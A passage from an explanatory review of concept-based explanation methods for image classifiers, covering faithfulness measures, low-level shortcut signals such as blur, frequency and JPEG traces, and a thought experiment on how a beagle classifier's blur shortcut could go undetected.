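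FACE's lead is large, but the new penalty may not have produced it. For ImageNet, Bhusal and colleagues recommend a λ of 10⁻⁵. In a separate experiment on ImageNet, the average divergence was 0.302 at every λ they tried from 10⁻²⁵, where the penalty is practically absent, to 10⁻⁵. It was higher at every larger λ, reaching 0.476 at λ = 1. If the penalty worked as intended, strengthening it should have reduced the divergence.

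The starting values of U and W had a much clearer effect. For the class "golf", FACE scored 0.39 on deletion when it started from random numbers and 0.92 from a decomposition of the activations. Some of its advantage over CRAFT could therefore come from a better starting point or a different optimisation procedure. The penalty may matter more for the face photographs, which were tested with a λ of 10⁵.

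Bhusal and colleagues name as a limitation that they did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts. This matters in examples such as the class "gray hair", where CRAFT's top concept shows hair, ICE's shows the forehead and FACE's shows facial features. They conclude that the network relies on facial features. But their scores measure the effect of a direction in the activations. "Facial features" is a person's description of the crops that represent that direction, and the scores do not test whether it is accurate.

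### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja rejected deletion tests as unreliable in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026). They argue that neither using a fill colour nor setting values to zero is sure to remove one concept completely and leave the others intact. The altered input may also be unlike anything the network normally receives, so the network's response may reveal little about its usual behaviour. In earlier work that they cite, researchers hid a model's reliance on an undesirable feature by changing how the model behaved on such inputs.

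Their own measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), leaves the image unchanged. It tests whether a simple calculation from the explanation reproduces the network's output. For each class, the estimated logit is

ŷ = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α_K c_K

where c_k is the amount of concept k in the image and α_k is its importance. SURF turns the estimated logits into probabilities and compares them with the network's. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the network gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the explanation gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the error is 0.2.

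Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF on explanations whose relative quality they knew. The classifier's own final weights served as a perfect explanation, with an error of 0. Replacing the importances with random numbers raised the error to 0.862, and randomising the concepts as well raised it to 0.883. Two older measures failed this check. ICE's measure ignores importances, so it still gave a perfect score when they were random. One version of the completeness test from Yeh and colleagues matched the network's predicted class for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and 97.6% with the fully random one.

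They then applied SURF to existing methods, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that recognises about 100 kinds of object:

| Explanation | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 1.3% |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
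| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods they tested is faithful, though they did not test ACE or FACE. They suggest this is partly because most methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. For example, SURF has to use concepts fitted to cows to estimate the "cow" logit for a photograph of a car.

CRAFT's explanations usually point to the right class, yet their probability error is almost as high as that of random explanations. Its importances are unsigned Sobol indices rather than weights, so multiplying and adding them may produce logits on the wrong scale. The experiment with perfect concepts and random importances gave a similar pattern, with the right top class in 97.5% of images but an error of 0.862. A poor SURF score can therefore mean that the importances are in unsuitable units, even if the concepts are good. Kumar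 and Ahuja argue in defence that the surrogate should be simple and use the importances because it represents the mental calculation a reader has to make to get from the concepts to the prediction.

The ranking also depends on the number of concepts. HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD when both have few concepts, but MCD overtakes it as the number grows. This qualifies the result Grobrügge and colleagues obtained from deletion curves.

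SURF covers only the last layer, and it doesn't test what the concepts mean. The perfect explanation in the check was a list of the network's weights, which no one could read as a list of objects or textures.

### Different images, different explanations

An explanation can depend as much on the images used to produce it as on the method. Ramaswamy and colleagues used two collections of photographs with labelled objects, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, which recognises 365 kinds of scene. With ADE20k, the main concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road".

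The choice of image collection also affected TCAV. Ramaswamy and colleagues took 32 concepts labeled in both ADE20k and Pascal and trained a CAV for each concept on each collection. The average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet on their own collections, both sets of CAVs ranked an image with the concept above one without it about 90% of the time. In a layer with hundreds of activations, many directions can separate the same examples, and the one that training finds depends on what else the collection contains. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

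These experiments used labelled concepts, so the numbers don't apply to automatic discovery, but its results probably depend on the images in a similar way. A discovery method can find only patterns that occur in the images it is given. If a shortcut appears in 2% of a class's photographs, a random sample of 50, the number ACE uses, has a 36% chance of containing none of them. If the engineer with the arthritis network explained it using X-rays from a hospital that prints no tags, none of the segments would contain the tag. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images that resemble the training data, which in her case would include X-rays with the tag.

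### Several properties in one region

Even with the right images and a reliable way to remove a region, deletion still removes all its properties together, as in the earlier example of sharply focused grass. Take the jerseys that ACE found for the basketball class. A jersey has a colour, a printed number, a texture and an outline. Imagine two networks, one that adds 3 to the basketball logit when it detects the colour, and another that adds 3 when it detects the number:

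| Change to the jersey | Network that uses the colour | Network that uses the number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Remove the whole jersey | 0 | 0 |
| Change the colour, keep the number | 0 | 3 |
| Erase the number, keep the colour | 3 | 0 |

Deletion and insertion tests use only the first two rows, where the networks behave identically. The networks behave differently in the last two rows, but a researcher would have to think of the property before changing it.

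A viewer might at least consider both colour and number, but few would think of sharp focus. A third network could respond to focus, because photographers tend to focus on the players, and its top concept could look the same.

Removing a concept from the activations, as FACE and CRAFT do, could separate properties such as jerseys and sharp focus if each had its own direction. But if the two nearly always occur together in the crops, the factorisation is unlikely to separate them. Even if it did, the example crops for both directions could show sharp pictures of jerseys.

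Human tests don't fill this gap, because they measure how well people recognise what they see. In Ghorbani and colleagues' odd-one-out task, hand-labelled concepts scored 97%, even though they came from people and not from the network. If a method correctly grouped segments by a compression trace that the classifier relies on, participants would see a lawn, a wheel and a face and could only guess which picture didn't belong, so an accurate concept would score poorly. A jersey concept could pass both the human test and the deletion test yet mislead every viewer about which property the classifier uses.

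In one experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues separated the arrangement of a class's parts from their colours and textures by pasting segments of the class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. Inception-V3 still classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra, and over 40% for more than half of the classes. Guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time. The network can evidently recognise many of these classes without the usual arrangement of parts. But each segment still combined colour, texture and focus, so the experiment can't show which of those the network used.

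## Low-level signals that classifiers learn

Like the hypothetical basketball network that responded to sharp focus, some real classifiers depend on low-level signals, which are properties of an image's pixel statistics rather than of an object or part in it. A network can encode a signal without using it, so the best evidence of dependence comes from tests that vary the signal while keeping the subject of the images the same.

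### Spatial frequency and blur

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of light and dark stripes that covers the whole image. Its spatial frequency is the number of cycles per pixel, where a cycle is one light stripe and one dark one. Stripes that repeat every 10 pixels have a frequency of 0.1. The gradual shading of a clear sky consists mostly of low frequencies, while blades of grass and sharp edges also contain high ones.

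Blur weakens the high frequencies. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, using weights that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This multiplies the strength of each frequency f by

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels keeps 97% of a wave's amplitude at 0.02 cycles per pixel, about 45% at 0.1 and under 1% at 0.25. A blurred lawn therefore keeps its colour and broad shading but loses its individual blades of grass. A filter that responds to fine detail is enough to tell a blurred lawn from a sharp one. Adebayo and colleagues blurred only the background, which confined the loss of detail to that part of the image.

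### Recognising a class from a few frequencies

Networks tend to first learn the frequencies that most easily separate the classes. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) trained networks on artificial images of four classes, one of which contained only one band of frequencies. The networks learned this class first, even when its band was the highest. Photographs of zebras have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, while photographs of hummingbirds are weaker than those of other classes at almost every frequency. One plausible reason is that hummingbird photographs often have soft, empty backgrounds.

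A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that a network relies on to recognise a class. To find such sets, Wang and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from a class's images and recorded how much the network's error increased. They kept the 5% of frequencies with the largest effect and filtered every test image down to those frequencies. They then calculated the true positive rate, which is the share of the class's images that the network still recognises, and the false positive rate, which is the share of other images that it wrongly assigns to the class.

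A ResNet18 (an 18-layer network) had a true positive rate of 80% for the class "zebra" on filtered images, compared with 96% on the originals. The false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 12%, so these frequencies pushed images of other things towards "zebra" too. The network also confidently classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra.

### Searching for frequencies that work together

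Testing frequencies one at a time can miss those that matter jointly. If two frequencies carry the same information, removing one changes little because the other remains. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) therefore introduces hierarchical frequency shortcut search (HFSS), which tests sets of frequencies together.

HFSS divides the range of frequencies into large blocks and draws many random selections, each containing 60% of the blocks. It filters training images with each selection and measures the network's error on every class. For each class, HFSS then splits the selections with the lowest error into smaller blocks and again keeps 60%. After six stages, about 5% of the frequencies remain (0.6⁶). For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the search took about nine days on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 354 days for the older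 method.

The two methods can be compared on a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the true positive rates on filtered images:

| Class | HFSS | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Wagon | 0 | 0 |
| Hummingbird | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Siamese cat | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Ox | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Golden retriever | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Frog | 0.78 | 0.14 |
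| Zebra | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Container ship | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Trailer truck | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The 2025 paper calls a shortcut strong if this rate is at least 0.6. By that standard, HFSS found strong shortcuts for airliner, Siamese cat, ox, frog, zebra and container ship, while the older method found them only for zebra and Siamese cat. The 2023 paper had named zebra and container ship, because it also looked for a high false positive rate. The false positive rate was only 4% for the Siamese cat frequencies, compared with 19% for container ship.

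The comparison in the table therefore leaves out half of the earlier test. A network that classified every filtered image as "ox" would have a true positive rate of 1 for oxen, even if it had learned nothing specific to them. HFSS may make this more likely, because it chooses among many random selections of frequencies by their error on a single class, and a selection can have a low error because it pushes every image towards that class. An image with 95% of its frequencies removed is also unlike anything in the training set, as were the photographs with blacked-out squares that ResNet-50 classified as mazes and crossword puzzles.

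On the full ImageNet, a ResNet18 recognised 66% of ordinary photographs of window screens, but 94% of those filtered to keep only a few frequencies. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network relies mainly on the selected frequencies. Another possibility is that the filtering leaves a mesh-like pattern, similar to a window screen, on any image.

Strong shortcuts were uncommon in this larger test. HFSS found them for 16 of the 1,000 classes in ResNet18, 18 in ResNet50, 30 in a vision transformer and 88 in a transformer that also uses convolutions. These counts may be too low, because Wang and colleagues limited the search to save time.

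Most of the shortcuts corresponded to textures, so a frequency shortcut can be visible, as a zebra's stripes are. The waves cover the whole image, but the texture they add up to can be confined to the animal. Classifiers did better on classes with shortcuts than on other classes when tested on corrupted photographs, which largely keep their textures, but worse when tested on cartoons, paintings and similar renditions.

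### Scanners and hospital routines

X-rays can contain traces of the machine that took them. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) ran 23,557 hip X-rays through Inception-V3 and trained simple classifiers on its activations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, but fractures with only 0.78. The scanner was the largest source of variation in the activations, although the network had learned its features from everyday photographs.

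To test whether the fracture classifier depended on such information, Badgeley and colleagues changed the comparison group. For each X-ray with a fracture, they selected one without a fracture from a similar case, using more and more variables to define "similar":

| Variables matched | AUC for fractures |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
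| All of these and hospital variables, such as scanner and department | 0.52 |

In the last group, the classifier did no better than guessing, so it had evidently predicted fractures from the circumstances that accompany them rather than from the bone. Because the test changed many variables together, we can't tell how much the scanner contributed.

The experiment may also have favoured such shortcuts. Badgeley and colleagues reduced the 2,048 activations for each image to the ten directions with the most variation, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. This reduction may have discarded fine detail about fractures. They repeated the matching with an earlier hip-fracture system by Gale and colleagues, which first cropped the image to the hip joint and kept a much higher resolution. Its AUC stayed at 0.99, though they had fewer variables to match.

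The engineer with the arthritis network would find it harder to recognise a trace left by a scanner than a hospital tag. Badgeley and colleagues did not establish where in the X-rays the scanner trace lies. They note that confounding signals can appear at the edge of an image, outside the patient's body, but a scanner could also affect the contrast or noise of every pixel.

### Camera and compression traces

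JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, breaks each block into frequencies and rounds their strengths, usually more coarsely for high frequencies. This changes pixels throughout the image, but at mild settings viewers rarely notice.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 vision encoders, networks that turn images into activations for use in other tasks, for traces of how an image was captured and processed. The traces were clearest in encoders trained to match images with text, such as CLIP. Using the activations of some of these encoders, a linear classifier could tell six levels of JPEG compression apart with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing.

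Camera traces were weaker but still detectable. Ramos and colleagues hid the central 95% of each photograph so that the classifier couldn't guess the camera from the subject. For every encoder trained with text, a linear classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine manufacturers. The traces therefore can't be confined to the main subject.

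Ramos and colleagues then tested whether the traces affected recognition. They classified each test image by the labels of the training images with the most similar activations, and varied which training images had the same compression as the test image. In an extreme arrangement, where only images of the wrong classes shared the test image's compression, accuracy fell considerably for the most sensitive encoders. When they assigned compression levels at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal.

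The camera test used 730 objects and scenes, each photographed once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same object or scene. One encoder was almost perfect when the wrong candidates were taken with a different type of camera from the query photograph, but its success rate fell below 85% when they were taken with the same type.

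Stojnić and colleagues trained ResNet50 on altered versions of ImageNet to examine how compression becomes a shortcut. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each class and varied the proportion of images that followed this rule. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the setting alone could narrow an image down to about 45 of them. As the proportion increased, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed by the same rule. Both sets of test images had the same content, so the difference must come from the compression.

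In the original ImageNet, the association between compression and class is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet a network trained on it encoded more information about compression than one trained on a version from which Stojnić and colleagues had removed the association, so even ordinary training seems to teach a weak version of this shortcut. They also found that adding Gaussian blur to the training images reduced sensitivity to compression and other processing, but had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces. This suggests that the processing traces lie largely in the high frequencies.

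Compression traces were strong in ResNet50's early layers, whatever the training data. In the later layers, they faded if the network had trained on the original ImageNet but grew stronger if compression predicted the class. ACE uses a late layer, so a compression trace that matters to the classifier should still appear in the activations that ACE groups.

Camera settings also vary with the subject of a photograph. In 40 million captioned web photographs, Stojnić and colleagues found that pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and that aperture differed between pictures of weddings and eyewear. When they trained networks on subsets in which topic and camera settings were more strongly associated, camera type interfered more with recognition. A wide aperture blurs the background, so a classifier could learn background blur as a shortcut even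 if no one planted it.

### Detectors of generated images

Compression is a particular problem for classifiers that distinguish real photographs from AI-generated images, because the two kinds have often been processed differently before they enter a dataset. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage, a widely used dataset, learn from differences in compression and image size. Removing these differences improved two networks by more than 11 percentage points on images from generators they had not been trained on.

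The problem persists in recent work. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that in one of its test collections, all the real images share one table of JPEG rounding steps and all the generated ones share another. A program could separate them perfectly using only the file header. One detector reached an AUC of 0.996 on this collection, but the paper does not establish how much of that came from the compression difference. A further test would be needed to show whether the detector uses it.

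*BIAS-ID* (2026) runs a test of this kind by compressing images and recording how each detector's score changes. It uses the detector AIDE to show why a drop in accuracy is not enough to measure bias. The paper argues that, in realistic use, such a detector's answer depends mostly on how compressed an image is rather than on whether it is real.

Different file formats can distort an evaluation even if the detector has learned nothing from them. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) studies methods that need no training on examples of real and fake images. One appeared to improve when the images were compressed more heavily, but about half of the improvement disappeared once every image had first been saved at the same JPEG quality. Most of the rest came from images made by one generator.

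A detector of generated images can learn a shortcut even when the real and generated images in its training data look alike. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) compares photographs with versions that a neural network has rebuilt almost pixel for pixel. The rebuilt versions contain more high-frequency detail, probably because JPEG compression had removed it from the originals. People hardly notice this difference, but a detector can exploit it. Low-level signals can also be real evidence, since a generator may leave faint traces in its images. A difference in compression is a shortcut when it reflects only how the dataset was assembled.

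### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Kim and colleagues made imperceptible changes to photographs until a network classified them as zebras. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes often contain real information about the class, rather than just noise that happens to confuse the network. They call a feature non-robust if it helps predict the label in ordinary images but a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels can make it indicate the wrong class.

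The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used a training set of slightly altered images, most of whose labels looked wrong to people. For example, a picture of a dog was altered until a network classified it as a cat, and was then labelled "cat". A new network trained on this set still classified ordinary, unaltered photographs much better than chance. It could have learned this only from the faint patterns that the alterations added, because the visible content pointed to other classes.

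*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) briefly mentions non-robust features as one reason shortcuts are hard to diagnose. Unlike a scanner trace, these features also predict the correct class in new images of the same kind, so they may reflect something real about dogs and cats. But they are a harder case for concept discovery, because nobody has a name for them or a setting, such as JPEG quality, that would vary them.

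The signals differ in where they lie, in whether people see them, and in how directly researchers have tested reliance:

| Signal | Has a location | People notice it | Test of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency shortcut | Sometimes, if it forms a texture on an object | Often, as texture, shape or colour | Keep only selected frequencies |
| Scanner trace | Not established | Not tested | Match cases on many variables, including the scanner |
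| Camera trace | Not confined to the subject | Rarely, apart from effects such as background blur | Change which camera took the wrong candidates |
| JPEG compression | No, it affects the whole image | Rarely at mild settings | Retrain with known associations, then recompress the test images |
| Non-robust feature | Usually not | No | Train on images in which only the faint pattern matches the label |

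### Signals that a network ignores

A network doesn't learn every signal that predicts the label. Hoffer, Fine and Soudry (2018), in *On the Blindspots of Convolutional Networks*, hid the correct label in the images of CIFAR-10, 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They tried six faint signals, including one pixel whose value gave the class, a different noise pattern for each class, and a tiny shift in the image's average value. A 56-layer ResNet classified 84.9% of the images correctly with or without any one of the signals. Much simpler models used the signals to reach between 98.4% and 100%.

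The ResNet could learn at least one of these signals. When Hoffer and colleagues put the single labelled pixel on blank images, the network classified them easily, so the rest of the photograph must have kept it from using the pixel before. They trained without the usual random shifts and flips of the training images, called augmentation, because augmentation would have made most of the signals undetectable. Whether a classifier uses a low-level signal therefore depends on how well the signal predicts the label, how strong it is, what else the images contain and how the classifier is trained.

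## Where a blur shortcut can be lost in the procedure

Suppose a network is trained to distinguish ten breeds of dog. In its training photographs, every beagle has a background softened by a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels, while the other breeds have sharp backgrounds. The network learns this low-level signal and adds to the beagle logit when the background lacks fine detail, whatever the background shows. An analyst who doesn't know this then runs concept discovery on the network. This is a thought experiment, so its outcomes are inferred from how the methods work, not measured.

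The analyst gives ACE 50 photographs of beagles. Thirty show a lawn, twelve show a wooden floor, and the other eight each show something different, such as snow, sand or a sofa. The dog fills about a third of each photograph, so about 97 of its 145 segments show background.

### Cutting

SLIC, the algorithm that segments images for ACE, places borders where colour changes, so blur alone does not create a border. In these photographs, sharpness changes only at the dog's outline, where the colour usually changes too. Blurred grass or wooden floor can still become a segment, but that segment always contains the grass or wood as well as the blur.

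Cutting the image into segments does more damage if the network responds to the contrast between a sharp dog and blurred surroundings, because a segment of lawn contains only the blurred side. HU-MCD, which outlines objects with a segmentation network, shrinks large background masks to hide the shape of the animal in front. This also removes the strip where the sharp and blurred areas meet.

Ghorbani and colleagues state in their method that concepts in images "are present in the form of groups of pixels", and later call this an assumption. Other methods build a similar assumption into their definitions. *DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2025) defines concepts as image regions that a segmentation or detection network picks out. It crops a rectangle around each region, groups the crops using CLIP's activations, and trains a new classifier that predicts the class from a weighted sum of the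 resulting concepts. A rectangle around a sharp beagle also includes some of the blurred lawn beside it, so the crop keeps the contrast in sharpness, but anyone looking at it would call it "dog".

Prasse and colleagues also use location to judge the quality of concepts. They placed each test image in a two-by-two grid with three others and made heatmaps for its five most important concepts. On average, 65% of the heatmap fell on the test image for photographs of scenes and 34% for photographs of birds, compared with 25% expected by chance. A concept for blur could pass this test if the other three images were sharp, because the heatmap only has to fall on the test image, not on a particular part of it. But the method would first have to find the concept in crops that a segmentation network had chosen for other reasons.

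### Methods that need a name for each region

In *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, Hinns and Martens (2024) look for shortcuts by editing one labelled segment of an image at a time. A segmentation network produces the segments and their labels. A table then lists how often editing each kind of segment changed the predicted class.

This works well for a shortcut that has a name. Hinns and Martens added watermarks to some photographs of horses and trained a network to distinguish horses from zebras. When their method found a watermark and filled it in, the prediction changed 24.5% of the time, slightly more often than for any other common kind of segment. They had to prompt a segmentation network with the word "watermark", because networks trained on the usual 133 labels cannot detect one. The table for the beagles could have a row for "grass"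 but not for "blur".

The choice of edit also matters. Hinns and Martens often blur a segment to remove its content, but they warn that this may have little effect on snow or still water. The same applies to a lawn that is already blurred. At 0.1 cycles per pixel, the original blur leaves 45% of a wave's amplitude, and a second blur of the same strength reduces this to 21%. The background becomes even softer, so the network should still predict "beagle", and the analyst might conclude that the background doesn't matter.

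Replacing the lawn with sharp, computer-generated grass would probably lower the beagle logit, but if the prediction changed, the change would be listed in the table under "grass". A region's name may not identify the feature the network used. Hinns and Martens gave the images of each handwritten digit a different background colour, and the network learned to use the colour. For all ten digits, their table listed 100% of the changed predictions under "background". We know colour was responsible only because the edit changed nothing else. The equivalent edit for the beagles would sharpen the existing grass, but an analyst would try this only if she already suspected blur.

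### Enlarging

ACE enlarges each segment to fill the network's input. Enlarging an image n times divides its spatial frequencies by n. A photograph contains no frequency above 0.5 cycles per pixel in either direction, so an enlarged segment contains almost nothing above 0.5/n:

| Segments per image | Average width | Enlargement | Highest frequency left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 77 pixels | 3.9 times | 0.13 |
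| 50 | 42 pixels | 7.1 times | 0.07 |
| 80 | 33 pixels | 8.9 times | 0.06 |

At its original size, the blurred lawn keeps 78% of the amplitude at 0.056 cycles per pixel and 27% at 0.13. At the network's input, an enlarged segment of sharp lawn therefore contains less fine detail than the blurred lawn in the training photographs. If the network uses a lack of detail above 0.1 cycles per pixel as a sign of a beagle, almost every small segment has that sign, including a piece of the dog's ear.

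Enlargement turns a blur of 2 pixels into one of about 18 pixels in the smallest segments, so the blurred lawn is still softer than the other. But the difference is now at lower frequencies than the network learned to use, and the later layers may respond to it weakly or not at all. A classifier that relies on blur is unlikely to be robust to this change of scale, because enlarging an image spreads out its detail, which has a similar effect to blurring.

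HU-MCD avoids this loss by keeping segments at their original size, but CRAFT doesn't, because it enlarges its crops.

### Grouping

Even if the enlarged segments preserve the signal, grouping may not bring it out. ACE explains one class at a time, and every beagle has a soft background. Suppose that the activations of each background segment are the sum of a part c, which depends on what the segment shows, and a part b, which the blur adds equally to all of them. The distance between two segments is then

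‖(c₁ + b) − (c₂ + b)‖ = ‖c₁ − c₂‖

The blur shared by the background segments cancels out, so k-means groups them by content alone. Real activations aren't exact sums of content and blur, but shared blur can still do little to separate one background segment from another. It can help separate the background from the sharp dog, but their content already does that.

Including other breeds would provide a contrast. DCBM groups crops from all classes together, so blurred lawns behind beagles and sharp lawns behind terriers could form different clusters. With Grobrügge and colleagues' HU-MCD, the user can choose images from one class or from the whole training set.

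ACE's filters may also discard useful evidence. In the beagle set, the snow comes from one photograph, which supplies about 97 segments. ACE keeps a cluster from so few photographs only if it has more than 100 segments, so it would drop the snow if the snow formed its own cluster. The same applies to the sand and the sofa. These rare backgrounds are valuable because they show that beagles appear against blurred surroundings of any kind, whereas the lawns, which easily pass the filters, suggest that the shortcut is grass.

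### Scoring and naming

The direction that separates the lawn cluster from random images may represent blur as well as grass, which would give the cluster a high TCAV score. The score is correct for that direction, but the analyst sees it next to a few pieces of lawn, so she may attribute it to grass alone. If the floor cluster also scores highly, this suggests that the network uses something the two surfaces share, but she could also conclude that it has learned where beagles are usually photographed.

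The choice of random images could make the result harder to interpret. If they are whole photographs, they contain finer detail than the enlarged segments, so the direction for every cluster may point partly towards blur. Even the dog's ear could then score higher because of the blur. The shortcut would raise many scores without making any one concept stand out to the analyst.

The way ACE displays its results could also hide the blur. Ghorbani and colleagues resize segments for some of their figures, which makes small pieces of a sharp photograph look soft too. A viewer might reasonably attribute the softness of the lawn to resizing and name the concept after the object.

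In some tests of understanding, noticing the blur would count as disagreement. Grobrügge and colleagues, for example, measured how similarly participants described the same concept. If most people wrote "grass" and one wrote "blurry", the one correct answer would lower the measured agreement.

### Destroyed, misattributed or misread

The analyst may end up with the same list, perhaps "fur", "ear" and "grass", after any of three failures:

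- **The signal is destroyed.** Cutting or enlarging removes the difference between soft and sharp backgrounds from the activations.
- **The signal is credited to its carrier.** The difference survives, but the concept tracks grass and takes the credit for the effect of blur.
- **The signal is found but misread.** The concept tracks softness on any surface, but people call it "grass" because most of its examples show lawns.

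We can distinguish these failures if we have the original photographs from before the blur was added. The first step is to confirm that the beagle logit falls when a sharp background replaces the soft one. We can then train a linear classifier to distinguish soft pieces from sharp ones by their activations, and measure how strongly the "grass" concept responds to different surfaces:

| Failure | Can a linear classifier distinguish soft pieces from sharp ones? | Concept's response to a sharp lawn | Concept's response to a soft floor |
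|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | No | Strong | Weak |
| Credited to its carrier | Yes | Strong | Weak |
| Found but misread | Yes | Weak | Strong |

If the linear classifier fails on the pieces, it should also be tried on whole photographs, where success would confirm that cutting or enlarging caused the loss. A concept could also respond only to soft grass, and therefore weakly to both surfaces in the table. It would contain the signal, but part of the signal's effect would still be attributed to the grass.

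The remedies differ too. Better clustering can't recover a signal that the pieces no longer contain. If the concept tracks grass, the analyst needs images of sharp lawns for comparison. If people have misread a concept that tracks softness, showing its strongest examples on several surfaces may be enough.

### Could the soft backgrounds form their own cluster?

The best objection to this account is that ACE might group the blurred backgrounds into a cluster of smooth textures. ACE can group segments by properties other than the object they show, as it did with wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces. A network that distinguishes calm water from wavy water might also distinguish a blurred lawn from a sharp one.

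The ocean example only partly supports the objection. The photographs in that class showed different kinds of water, which the clustering could separate, but the beagle photographs contain only soft lawns. To form a cluster of smooth textures, the procedure would have to group grass, wood and snow by their softness, even though a classifier's late layers tend to represent objects better than textures.

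This becomes more likely as the blur gets stronger. With σ = 10 pixels, a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels keeps less than 1% of its amplitude. Grass and carpet become smooth patches that differ in little but colour. They might form one cluster of smooth surfaces, or separate clusters of plain green and plain brown. People would also notice such a strong blur more easily. Adebayo and colleagues' judgment that ACE would miss background blur is therefore likely, but not certain, to hold for mild blur.

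### Factoring the activations of whole images

ICE and MCD pass whole images through the network and look for concepts in the activations at each position, so they avoid the losses from cutting and enlarging. They can still credit the blur to the grass. Suppose that a layer has three activations, which respond to grass, wood and softness. The backgrounds then have these activations:

| Background | Activations |
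|---|---|
| Soft lawn | (6, 0, 3) |
| Soft floor | (0, 6, 3) |
| Sharp lawn | (6, 0, 0) |
| Sharp floor | (0, 6, 0) |

With only beagle photographs, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) can reconstruct both soft backgrounds exactly from two concepts, (6, 0, 3) and (0, 6, 3). People would call these "grass" and "floor", and neither isolates softness. If we add the sharp backgrounds from other breeds and allow three concepts, the only exact solution, apart from rescaling, is (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which gives softness its own concept. With more than three concepts, NMF could again represent soft grass and soft wood separately, so even in this simple case softness isn't guaranteed its own concept.

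MCD's remainder, the part of the activations outside all its concepts, could also help reveal the shortcut. If no concept captures the blur, part of the beagle logit comes from the remainder, with a heatmap that covers the background and stops at the dog. In the police van example from Vielhaben and colleagues, the background remainder lowered the logit. A remainder that raises the logit of only one breed would be more suspicious.

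The blur won't show up in the remainder if one of the concepts includes it. An MCD concept can have several dimensions, so a "grass" concept could represent grass along one axis and softness along another. Suppose a sharp lawn has coordinates (6, 0) on these axes, a soft lawn has (6, 3), and the weights for the beagle class are (0, 1). MCD measures a concept's strength by the length of its vector, which is 6 for the sharp lawn and about 6.7 for the soft one. The sharp lawn adds 0 to the beagle logit and the soft lawn adds 3. MCD produces separate maps of a concept's strength and its relevance to the class. Comparing these maps for sharp and soft lawns would show that something other than the amount of grass affects the logit.

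HU-MCD includes the remainder when it calculates the logit, but its deletion test can't reveal the same problem because the test excludes segments aligned with the remainder. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that such segments are "assumed not to encapsulate substantial conceptual significance". That assumption may be reasonable when the aim is to test recognisable concepts.

### Does information about a cue stay in its place?

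A heatmap of the remainder helps only if the activations at each position describe that part of the image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested whether this holds in later layers. Their main experiments used pictures of birds on land or water and pictures of cars with misleading backgrounds or objects. For each image, they made a second version with the misleading cue, such as a water background, removed. They ran both versions through the network and replaced the original image's activations at the cue's location with those from the second version, one layer at a time.

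They measured how much of the cue's effect this replacement removed:

W = (original logit − logit after replacement) / (original logit − logit without the cue)

Suppose a bird's logit is 8 with the water and 5 without it. If replacing the background's activations at an early layer lowers the logit to 5.6, W is 0.8, so the replacement has removed most of the water's effect. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the logit only to 7.7, W is 0.1. At that layer, the activations that weren't replaced are enough to preserve most of the effect.

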